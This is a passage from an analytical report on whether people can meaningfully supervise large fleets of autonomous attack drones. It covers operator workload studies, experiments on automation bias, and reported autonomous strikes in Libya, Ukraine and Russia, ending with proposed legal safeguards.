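Accident reports can't settle the comparison either. They show how a failure happened, and without them few outsiders would know that a missing IFF reply can come from a software fault on the ship that sent the query. But calculating how often such failures happen also requires knowing how many times crews in a similar position made the right decision. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the *Gettysburg* shootdown, according to Air Force Times, but nobody has published how many friendly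 aircraft the ships tracked and correctly left alone. Near misses may never reach an investigator. Even in this case, Central Command mentioned only the jet that was shot down in its first announcement.

The reports also don't show what people would have done without the automation. A crew with no Aegis might have spared the F/A-18 and later lost the ship to a real missile, much as the *Stark*'s crew held their fire and were hit. Because the same engagement can't be rerun with different equipment, a fair comparison has to come from experiments in which similar people face the same targets with and without a machine's help.

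## Experiments on people supervising many machines

Most experiments of that kind show people one target at a time. Someone in charge of several hundred drones must also find time to look at each target, which limits how many drones one person can handle, however good their judgment is.

### How many robots one person can handle

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively. A simple estimate of it uses two measurements. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot can work well without attention. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator spends on it at each intervention. While one robot works alone, the operator can serve NT/IT others, so:

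fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs a new route, and the operator takes 10 seconds to choose one. The operator can serve six other drones in that minute and return to the first just in time, so the fan-out is 7.

That schedule works only if the drones take turns. If they need help at random moments, and some problems take longer than others, a queue forms. A standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of about 16 seconds for each of the seven drones before the operator turns to it, even though the operator would be idle almost a fifth of the time. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone flies about 270 metres in 16 seconds.

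Operators also lose track of what each drone is doing. If they need 5 seconds to work that out before every 10-second intervention, the fan-out falls from 7 to 5.

Large, sudden increases in the size of a swarm seem to make it harder to monitor. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people online a series of seven-second clips, each with between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to their accuracy, but it fell when eight or more were added and rose when eight or more were removed. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could report a missing drone automatically, so the task measures attention rather than performance at a job an operator would really do. But a commander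 who receives 50 more drones in the middle of an attack could well have the same trouble.

The best way to raise fan-out is to command drones in groups. If one 10-second order moves ten drones, and each group can then work alone for a minute, one operator can handle seven groups, or 70 drones. However, an order to a group may take longer to compose, and Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need to examine single robots to find a fault. They consider it impractical to name one maximum for all swarms, because the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour.

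Fan-out is also an incomplete measure for weapons. A drone that finds and attacks targets without operator input has unlimited neglect time, and so unlimited fan-out, but its operator has no influence over what it hits. A vendor's claim that one person can run 500 drones may therefore only mean that the drones rarely require input from that person.

### One commander and 100 robots

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run the best-documented field trials. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of cooperating aircraft, reports that one mission commander supervised several such aircraft in DARPA's CODE programme, and that some of the trials took place without radio contact or GPS. While the radio was off, the commander must have relied on orders given beforehand, as the operator of a jammed drone would.

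A later DARPA programme, OFFSET, aimed for swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots in towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied an OFFSET team during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a building with no view of the swarm. The first robots went out under a mission plan written in advance. After that, the commander mostly chose tactics, such as surveying a particular building, and software decided which robots to send. Each robot planned its own route. Oregon State University quotes Julie Adams, who works there, comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

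To measure workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter recorded noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these readings into a score, and 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, the commander also rated their workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

Over 12 shifts, the algorithm produced 12,181 usable scores, of which 377, about 3 per cent, were in overload. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander launched as many robots as possible, and 16 per cent of the scores in the first 35 minutes were in overload. Eight of the 12 shifts reached overload. *GURU* puts more weight on these repeated overloads than on the low overall rate.

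The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, and the size of the swarm doesn't seem to have caused it. The communications network had failed, and the commander was trying to send orders by hand to just 30 simulated vehicles. One commander described periods when the robots' position reports arrived at least half a minute late, saying "We were flying blind." Choosing individual robots was also demanding. When the commanders couldn't rely on the software to do it, one of them said, they "were stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for anything else. This is good evidence for commanding groups rather than individual robots, at least while the equipment works.

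The evidence that one person can do the job is weaker than the "Yes!" suggests. Adams and colleagues studied only two commanders, both of whom had worked on the system since 2017 and helped to develop it. An ordinary soldier might do much worse. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers couldn't measure visual workload, which is probably a large part of the job. Instead, they used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter failed on every shift. Stress probably also inflated some of the workload scores by raising the commanders' heart rates, which would make the job look harder than it was.

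The figure of 100 comes from the visitors' day, when one commander deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, including simulated ones added after the visitors had left. The swarm also needed many other people to change batteries, watch for safety hazards and run the software that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, describes five human roles, including an engineer who watched the network and the condition of individual robots. Adams has said that the work is not "a final solution that shows everything is OK", according to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*.

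For armed drones, the study's most important limit is that it measured how hard the commanders worked, not how well they judged targets. Printed codes on walls and boxes stood in for enemies and civilians, so the robots could identify them easily. Adams and colleagues expect that more recognition errors could increase the commander's workload. Video might help the commander check the robots' identifications, but in earlier exercises the team had found live video of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the network could carry few of them. The robots had no contact at all inside buildings.

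A DARPA contest in underground robotic exploration, which allowed each team one human supervisor, shows why such checks matter. According to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), one team designed its robots to work with very little human help, but at the first event the supervisor noticed that they sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, and the team had to improve the controls to reduce it.

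### The staff needed to approve every target

Suppose a force has 500 drones in the air, and each proposes a target every ten minutes. That makes 50 proposals a minute. If an operator needs 20 seconds to examine each one, the proposals create 1,000 seconds of work every minute, so the force needs at least 17 operators.

With only 17 operators, each would have to work 98 per cent of the time. If proposals arrived at random and some took longer to check than others, the average proposal would eventually wait about 54 seconds before anyone looked at it. A lorry driving at 50 kilometres an hour would move 750 metres in that time. If the force plans for each operator to be busy 70 per cent of the time, it needs 24 of them, and the average wait falls below a second.

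| Time to check each proposal | Operators needed with no slack | Operators needed if each is busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 | 6 |
| 10 seconds | 9 | 12 |
| 20 seconds | 17 | 24 |
| 60 seconds | 50 | 72 |

A single officer approving every target for 500 drones would have 1.2 seconds for each proposal, barely enough to press a button. With 24 operators, each would be responsible for about 21 drones, whereas ordinary first-person-view drones need a pilot each. Many forces could therefore provide enough operators to approve every target, though this gives up much of the saving that vendors promise.

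The steady rate of 50 a minute is also a simplification. One-way drones leave the queue as they attack, so the workload soon falls unless the force launches more. Drones launched together also tend to arrive together, which makes the peak worse. If 300 found something to attack in the same minute, 24 operators working without a break would need more than four minutes to clear the backlog. Their commander would be under pressure to shorten the checks or let the drones attack without them.

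Suppose one proposed target in 100 is really a bus, so the first 500 include about five buses. If the operators caught half of them, drones would still attack two or three. The operators might also wrongly reject one real tank in 20, or about 25 tanks, but those drones would still be flying and could propose the tanks again. Killing the people on a bus is irreversible, so a check that delays some attacks on real tanks can be worthwhile even when the operators are less accurate overall than the software.

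The calculation depends heavily on whether operators catch a tenth of the buses, half of them or nearly all. Each operator would handle about two proposals a minute and see a bus roughly once every 48 minutes. Like the Patriot crews, operators would mostly approve the machine's proposals, which would usually be correct.

### How often people give way to a machine

Automation bias would lead operators to approve some of those buses as targets. An operator may accept the machine's answer without looking at the picture, or may look, see a bus and decide that the machine must be right. Giving operators more time helps mainly with the first error.

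In the largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. For comparison, some participants received no advice in some rounds.

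Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The researchers estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore be worse than none, so short training courses call for caution.

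*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, played drone operators. They saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile.

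When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It made little difference whether the robot looked human. Participants changed their minds 65 per cent of the time even when the robot only displayed its answers in a text box.

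The two results are closer than they look, because Horowitz and Kahn counted switches in all rounds with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted participants about half the time. If hardly anyone switched when the adviser agreed, as Holbrook and colleagues found in their own experiments, participants switched roughly 45 per cent of the time when the adviser disagreed.

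Deferring to the AI was sometimes reasonable. In practice rounds, participants in the aircraft experiment identified only 53 per cent of aircraft correctly, so most had little reason to trust their own judgement. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every round wrong. Trained operators might also switch less often.

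In the drone experiment, participants could not look at the evidence again or find out whether they had been right. They rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although its answers were random. A real operator could usually study the picture for longer, but might also never learn what a one-way drone had hit. Without that feedback, a machine can be wrong for a long time before its users notice.

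*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a starker case, in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Without advice, nobody chose the person labelled C. When they learned that an AI system had named C, 35 per cent chose C, and one explained that "artificial intelligence does not lie".

Some newer evidence suggests the opposite problem. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own evidence. Fact-checkers can form an opinion from what they read, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a symbol, which probably explains much of the difference. But the fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high, so people who would hold too firmly to their own view may still not try to form one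 in those cases.

In the fact-checking study, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. In a drone force, this policy would reduce the number of operators needed, but it would also remove the human check when the recogniser confidently mistakes a bus for a tank. A website can correct a bad fact-check the next day, but a missile strike cannot be undone, so a policy that works well for fact-checking may be much too risky for weapons.

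How a machine presents its judgement may also matter. *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared an artificial teammate that reported what it "thinks" a target is with one that reported having "marked" the target and asked for consent. People distrusted the first kind most, and the paper suggests that they may be more willing to take a mark at face value. If so, showing people a vehicle already labelled "enemy" with a button to confirm would be a poor way to catch mistakes.

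### How far the results apply to soldiers

Most of these participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little, because fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. That conclusion seems hasty, since their own results show that skill at the task changes how often people defer. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't resemble military procedure and recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police officers.

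*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 62 US military cadets whose average age was 19. For three months, each cadet worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped to gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, which ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

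The assistant advised the cadets in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Of the cadets with a robot assistant, 49 per cent changed their answer, as did 48 per cent of those with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

The robot thus influenced cadets who had worked with it for months about as much as a human colleague influenced other cadets. This doesn't show that the cadets trusted it too much, because the dilemma had no correct answer. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. The cadets were also not experienced officers. The study is better evidence that military training doesn't make people immune to a machine's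 advice than that soldiers would approve an attack on a bus.

The public experiments are hard to apply to a drone fleet, partly because their machines were often wrong. An army-tested recogniser would usually be right, so operators would have better reasons to trust it and less practice at catching its errors. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who trusted AI in general changed their answers more often when they believed the system had undergone "extensive testing and training". An operator who knew that a drone had passed its tests might keep trusting it after an untested update.

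The other difference is that participants in both the aircraft and drone experiments gave their own answer before hearing the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate first might reduce overtrust, as a similar measure did in a study of healthy meal planning. Their own participants had unlimited time for that first answer, and most still deferred to the machine. An operator approving drone targets would normally see the machine's answer first and might never form an independent one.

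### Which choices remain real

Approval of each target can remain a real choice for a fleet of 500 only if the number of operators grows with the number of proposals. Each operator also needs a picture clear enough to show a bus and permission to leave a proposal unanswered. Doubling the fleet without adding operators halves the time for each decision. The experiments don't show the point at which approval becomes a formality. With only a second or two for each target, though, an operator could do little except trust the machine, and people often did that even when they had more time.

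*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review that deals mainly with disaster response, raises the concern that operators may keep formal responsibility after losing the practical means to interrupt or disagree. That would describe the officer with 1.2 seconds per target well. The officer's name would be on 50 approvals a minute, and an investigator could easily blame the officer for the one that led to a strike on a bus.

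Approving a group attack as a whole scales better to large fleets. An officer who studies a formation of 30 tanks for ten minutes spends an average of 20 seconds on each, as much as the operators in the staffing example. The officer can do this before launch, when no drones are waiting for a decision, and it takes no more work for 300 drones than for 50. OFFSET gives some support to this approach, because its commanders managed best when they gave orders to groups and let the software choose the robots.

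But the officer makes a real choice only about the targets he or she studied. If the tanks scatter or a bus joins the column, somebody has to notice and change the order. One OFFSET commander complained that there was no real way to amend the mission plan once the mission had started, so the commanders had to respond to surprises with new orders. In a group attack on real vehicles, the drones would also have to recognise the right ones, which OFFSET made easy with printed codes.

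A *veto* lets each attack go ahead unless a person stops it. It saves no staff if every attack is still checked, because checking an attack takes as many people as approving it. If there were 50 attacks a minute and a lone supervisor needed 20 seconds to check each one, the supervisor could examine three of them, or 6 per cent, and would have no real choice about the rest. When supervisors fall behind, a drone that needs approval waits, while a drone subject to a veto attacks. Waiting is usually the safer mistake for drones hunting vehicles in a town, but it may not be for an interceptor facing an incoming missile, so a veto makes more sense for the interceptor.

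A supervisor could also stop the whole fleet with one command, which takes no longer for 500 drones than for five. To give that command in time, the supervisor has to notice a problem from a few attacks among many. If the display ran half a minute late, as it sometimes did for OFFSET's commanders, the drones would have begun another 25 attacks before the first mistake appeared on the screen.

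## Autonomous drones in war since 2020

A command to stop a fleet works only if the drones receive it. In Ukraine, both armies jam each other's radios along the front, so a drone often loses contact with its pilot shortly before it would have attacked. Manufacturers have responded by giving drones software that lets them continue without a pilot.

### Why jamming leads to autonomy

Pilots control most first-person-view drones by radio. A jammer blocks the drone's video or the pilot's commands by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone dives towards a target near the ground.

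A drone that has lost its link can crash, circle to try to regain contact, or use its own camera to finish the attack. An army that wants to hit its targets will usually prefer the last option. But if the link fails a kilometre from the target, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes a minute to arrive, and the pilot cannot call it off during that time, even if another vehicle drives into its path.

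Drones can resist jamming without autonomy by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands and can't be jammed. The pilot can keep control until impact. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russia and Ukraine both had trouble with machine-learning drones at the front in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to mass-producing fibre-optic ones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the cable's weight reduces the drone's payload and endurance. Homing software resists jamming without that loss of payload and endurance.

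### Finishing an attack that a person chose

Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, uses the simplest form of autonomous guidance. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the drone's computer follows that patch of the picture by its contrast and movement and steers towards it, whether or not it still has a link to the operator. According to CSIS, the drone doesn't classify what it is following, so it would not recognise that the patch had changed from a tank to a bus.

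Something similar may have happened to the Lancet, a more expensive Russian drone. The Institute for the Study of War reports that footage published in January 2024 shows a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. If it had hit a parked car instead, the Russians would have had little reason to report the fault.

This kind of homing is already common. CSIS found that every mass-produced Molniya has it, and cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancet launches. Ukrainian front-line units increasingly use drones that can complete an attack without the operator, according to *NYT* (2026), Charter 97's summary of New York Times reporting.

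The Bumblebee is a drone made by Swift Beat, a company belonging to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that it can recognise a target from a stored set, lock on and strike under jamming, with or without a pilot. Their account does not establish how often the brigade flies it without a pilot.

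A Ukrainian quoted by Мартищенко in *«Знайшов – уразив»* was delighted that recognition software could spot a target a kilometre away and put a square round it before a person could see it. A pilot who approves the target at that distance is trusting the software's identification, and can't check it again if the link fails as the drone approaches.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, combined human choice with this kind of backup. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, but each drone carried software that could pick out and rank targets and adjust its course if the signal dropped. President Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones and as many operators. If so, every drone had its own operator, and the attack is not evidence of how well one person can control many drones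 over long distances. The targets were also unusually easy to recognise, since parked bombers are large, stand still and have few civilians around them.

### Claims that drones chose their own targets

Israel's Harpy has hunted radars by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security, but few civilian objects emit a signal like a radar's. Recent claims concern drones that search with a camera for vehicles, people or equipment, and the evidence for those claims is uneven.

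| Place and date | Drone | Strongest public evidence | Reported casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Tripoli, March 2020 | Kargu-2 | One paragraph in a report by UN experts | Not clearly stated |
| Near Chasiv Yar, mid-2024 | Ten Ukrainian drones | The developer's word | Russian soldiers, number unknown |
| Ukraine, from February 2025 | V2U | Wrecks that Ukrainian specialists took apart | Civilians, number unknown |
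| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Molniya | Wrecks that Ukrainian specialists took apart and partly showed to reporters | Three civilians killed |

In March 2021 a UN panel reported that forces allied with Libya's government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops with armed drones or with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" (reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Many people took this as the first autonomous attack on human beings.

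The paragraph doesn't establish that. It lists several kinds of weapon without specifying which hit anything, and it doesn't say for certain that an autonomous weapon killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. The phrase "without requiring data connectivity" would also describe a drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator has already marked. The manufacturer, STM, says that an operator carries out the whole strike. İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, said that the Turkish forces' procedure for giving the final order was clear and ruled out an autonomous attack, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. STM and Demir both had an interest in denying it. No wreck, flight log or witness account is public, so the question remains open.

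The evidence on Russia's V2U is better because Ukraine has recovered several. It is a one-way attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. It carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer sold for robotics, and navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence also concluded that the drone can search for and select targets, but that an operator could take over through a Ukrainian SIM card.

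A drone with a working modem may have had a person choosing its targets. CSIS reports that V2U drones recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, while those recovered in October and November had none. Nobody could have intervened in the later drones' flights after launch. But a drone without a modem could still have flown to a point that somebody chose beforehand. To show that it picked its own target, investigators need to know what its software was designed to detect and how it selected targets.

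The sources are uncertain how autonomous Russia's drones are. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that whether the V2U can identify troops depends on how well its makers trained it, and that there is probably "a lot of nuance" in the answer. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that no independent source has confirmed Ukraine's classification. CSIS writes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

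In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a sign that the drones chose the target as a group. But V2Us still had modems a month later, so an operator might have redirected them, which makes the incident much weaker evidence than the same attack would have been in November.

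### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case so far is a strike on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that the drone itself then chose an object there, most likely a propane tank.

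In the wreck from the fatal strike, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and no antenna. The module was not encrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain pictures and code, which they said revealed the types of target the drone had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two other wrecks were genuine, but the Times report doesn't show the wreck from the fatal strike, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out. The account of what the software did therefore rests on Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with the one they accuse, though the physical parts support it.

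Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Bondar also wrote the CSIS study of the V2U, according to Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, so her statement and the study shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The study had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties in April. The Zaporizhzhia case may differ because investigators could read the target list.

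According to The Insider, the drone that caused these deaths failed to get round a building next to the petrol station, so the immediate fault was in navigation. Nothing published suggests that it mistook a person for a propane tank. But the Russians had also sent it to the station, which an operator with a perfect radio link might have attacked on purpose. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was testing these drones on civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as on recruitment offices.

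Some experts argue for requiring AI on weapons, because a shell or an unguided bomb falls without any check on what is underneath it. They could be right where an army wants to spare civilians and has trained the software to do so, but the AI doesn't protect people near a target it was trained to find.

### Ukraine's tests

Ukraine may have gone further, and done so earlier. In June 2026 the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a mid-2024 trial near Chasiv Yar, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). In his account, ten drones went into "Terminator mode", cut their radio links, searched an area and killed Russian soldiers. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

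Kyiv has not confirmed the trial, and Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated it. Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones sent back no video, so it is unclear how anyone knows whom they hit. Another drone might have filmed the results, or troops might have found the bodies, but the published accounts don't mention either. In this mode, civilians, surrendering soldiers and Ukrainian troops are protected only by being outside the area.

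Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, though officials were discussing with companies whether to loosen the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. The tests may comply with the ban if the drones attack only equipment, but people are usually near targets such as radars and trucks.

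### How large the groups are

Drone groups flown in combat have been far smaller than the fleets vendors advertise. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that divides the work among several drones once an operator sets an objective. An officer told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that one unit had used it in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. The unit commonly sent one reconnaissance drone and two attack drones against a trench. Other units had flown up to eight drones together, and the company had tested 25 and was preparing for 100, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025).

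According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the officer said that a mission took three people instead of nine. For three drones, that is still one person per drone. The reduction matters in a war short of soldiers, but it is not evidence that one officer could supervise hundreds of drones. It is also uncertain whether such groups are routine, because some sources describe "regular use" and others only tests or isolated cases.

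Russian groups are about the same size. CSIS describes six or seven V2Us flying in formation, apparently without radio. It infers from pictures that the drones may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings. The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was one of about six, none of which was transmitting. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt promoted a large drone that would command up to ten smaller ones, but CSIS found no sign that anyone had used such a swarm in combat.

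All this is a small part of the drone war. The officer's 100 operations, with three drones each, would account for about 300 drones. Ukraine's forces used about 10,000 a month in 2024 and averaged more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

### How Ukraine changes its drones

By 2025 more than 500 Ukrainian companies were building 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year. No testing office could test every version. Soldiers and manufacturers generally say they change radios and software within weeks, because a whole delivery of drones may be useless once the enemy starts jamming the frequency they use. Nobody appears to publish a log of these changes, so the pace is hard to check.

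Ukraine's Defence Ministry must approve a drone model before the state can buy it in bulk, and it shortened that procedure during the war. Brave1, a government body set up in 2023, helps companies arrange trials and meet units that might use their products. But units also get drones from charities or buy their own, and workshops near the front may replace a drone's radio before it flies. The drone a crew launches is therefore not always the one that passed a trial.

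Crews tend to report faults to manufacturers informally. A crew that loses five drones over the same wood in one afternoon can message the manufacturer that evening. Some companies also collect data from use. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that Swarmer's software has been used in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 and that the results are used to improve it. The figure doesn't show how many of those missions involved a group of drones or an attack. Use has exposed some faults in the software. At one stage the drones exchanged so many messages that they overloaded their own network.

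Russia has a similar feedback loop. The Molniya began in garage workshops, and the state paid for mass production only after it had worked in combat. Private drone schools let trainees try new systems at length and pass their complaints to engineers. CSIS sees this as a strength, and it clearly is one for producing effective drones. But under the same system, the V2U went from having a modem to having none in about three months. This small hardware change removed any chance of stopping the drone. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a change would at least raise the question of whether a new senior review was needed.

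Whether fast feedback can replace formal testing depends on the fault. A crew notices at once when the video freezes, a battery dies in the cold or a jammer brings the drone down. Thousands of crews looking for such problems in real conditions will probably find them sooner than testers on a range would. The front is an especially good place to test resistance to jamming, because the enemy's newest jammers are there.

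Pilots can't give useful feedback when a drone attacks the wrong target after losing its link, because their screen is blank whether it hits a tank or a bus. In a formal test, an observer would see what it hit. Crews also have little reason to look for misses, because a Ukrainian government scheme gives units points for hits confirmed on video, which they can exchange for more drones. Crews may also be killed before they can report a problem, as Kramer notes that pilots have become prime targets for the other side.

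The Ukrainian cycle can therefore replace much of developmental testing, but it reveals very little about whom the drones hit by mistake.

### Jammed by their own side

An army's jammers also disrupt its own drones. A jammer protecting a trench blocks friendly and enemy control signals alike if they use the same frequency, so drone crews have to agree with the jammer's operators when to switch it off. Soldiers on both sides have complained of losing drones this way. Neither army publishes a count of these losses, and a pilot whose screen goes blank may not know whose jammer caused it.

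A drone that needs no radio avoids this problem but may be harder for its own side to recognise. On 3 July 2026, three days before the petrol-station strike, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov warned that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale over Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors did not work on them (24 Канал, *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ*, 2026). These detectors generally pick up a drone's radio signals. Ukrainian troops would have just as much trouble detecting a Ukrainian drone that sent no signals, and if they did see it, they would have no signal to show it was theirs.

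### LUCAS and the war with Iran

Central Command has confirmed that it used LUCAS drones in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its statement does not establish who or what selected each target.

The Shahed-136, the Iranian drone that LUCAS copies, normally flies to coordinates loaded before launch. If American crews used LUCAS in the same way, people chose the targets. The Pentagon has said nothing about autonomous offensive weapons, as Just Security noted, so it is unclear whether any LUCAS drones found their own targets.

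The most important human judgment about a drone that flies to coordinates comes before launch. If the coordinates are out of date, the drone can work perfectly and still destroy the wrong building.

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children shows how serious errors at that stage can be, though it is not a case about drone fleets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven, a system that uses AI to help find and process targets, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and that press reports citing US officials blame the strike on old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one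 every 86 seconds. That pace suggests there was little time for rechecking, although many people were working at once, so the average isn't the time anyone had for each target.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September raised the same worry about targeting in general. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, quoted by Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

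### What the battlefield record leaves out

Nobody publishes a count of how often drones have attacked without a link to an operator, let alone how often they chose the target. Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia could therefore have resulted from ten autonomous flights or several thousand. The 200,000 drones that Ukraine used each month can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they include reconnaissance drones and ordinary piloted ones.

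The wrecks are also a biased sample, because investigators learn most from drones that failed to explode, and Ukrainian specialists examine mainly Russian drones. Any Ukrainian drones that attacked autonomously came down among Russian troops, which may be one reason the public evidence of autonomy on the Ukrainian side consists of statements rather than recovered electronics.

Small Wars Journal warns that attacks without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, making violations of the law harder to prove and easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators were lucky that the module was not encrypted. If the next module is encrypted, they may be able to show that no pilot was flying the drone, but not what it was searching for.

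## Proposed safeguards and how well the evidence supports them

Investigators would depend less on lucky finds like the unencrypted module in Zaporizhzhia if armies had to keep records of what their drones attacked. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced in June 2026, would require American forces to keep such records. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to choose or recommend targets, and includes many of the safeguards proposed for drone fleets. It doesn't appear to have become law. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, was still asking lawmakers on 22 October to put such rules into the annual defence bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

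### Approving a family of drones

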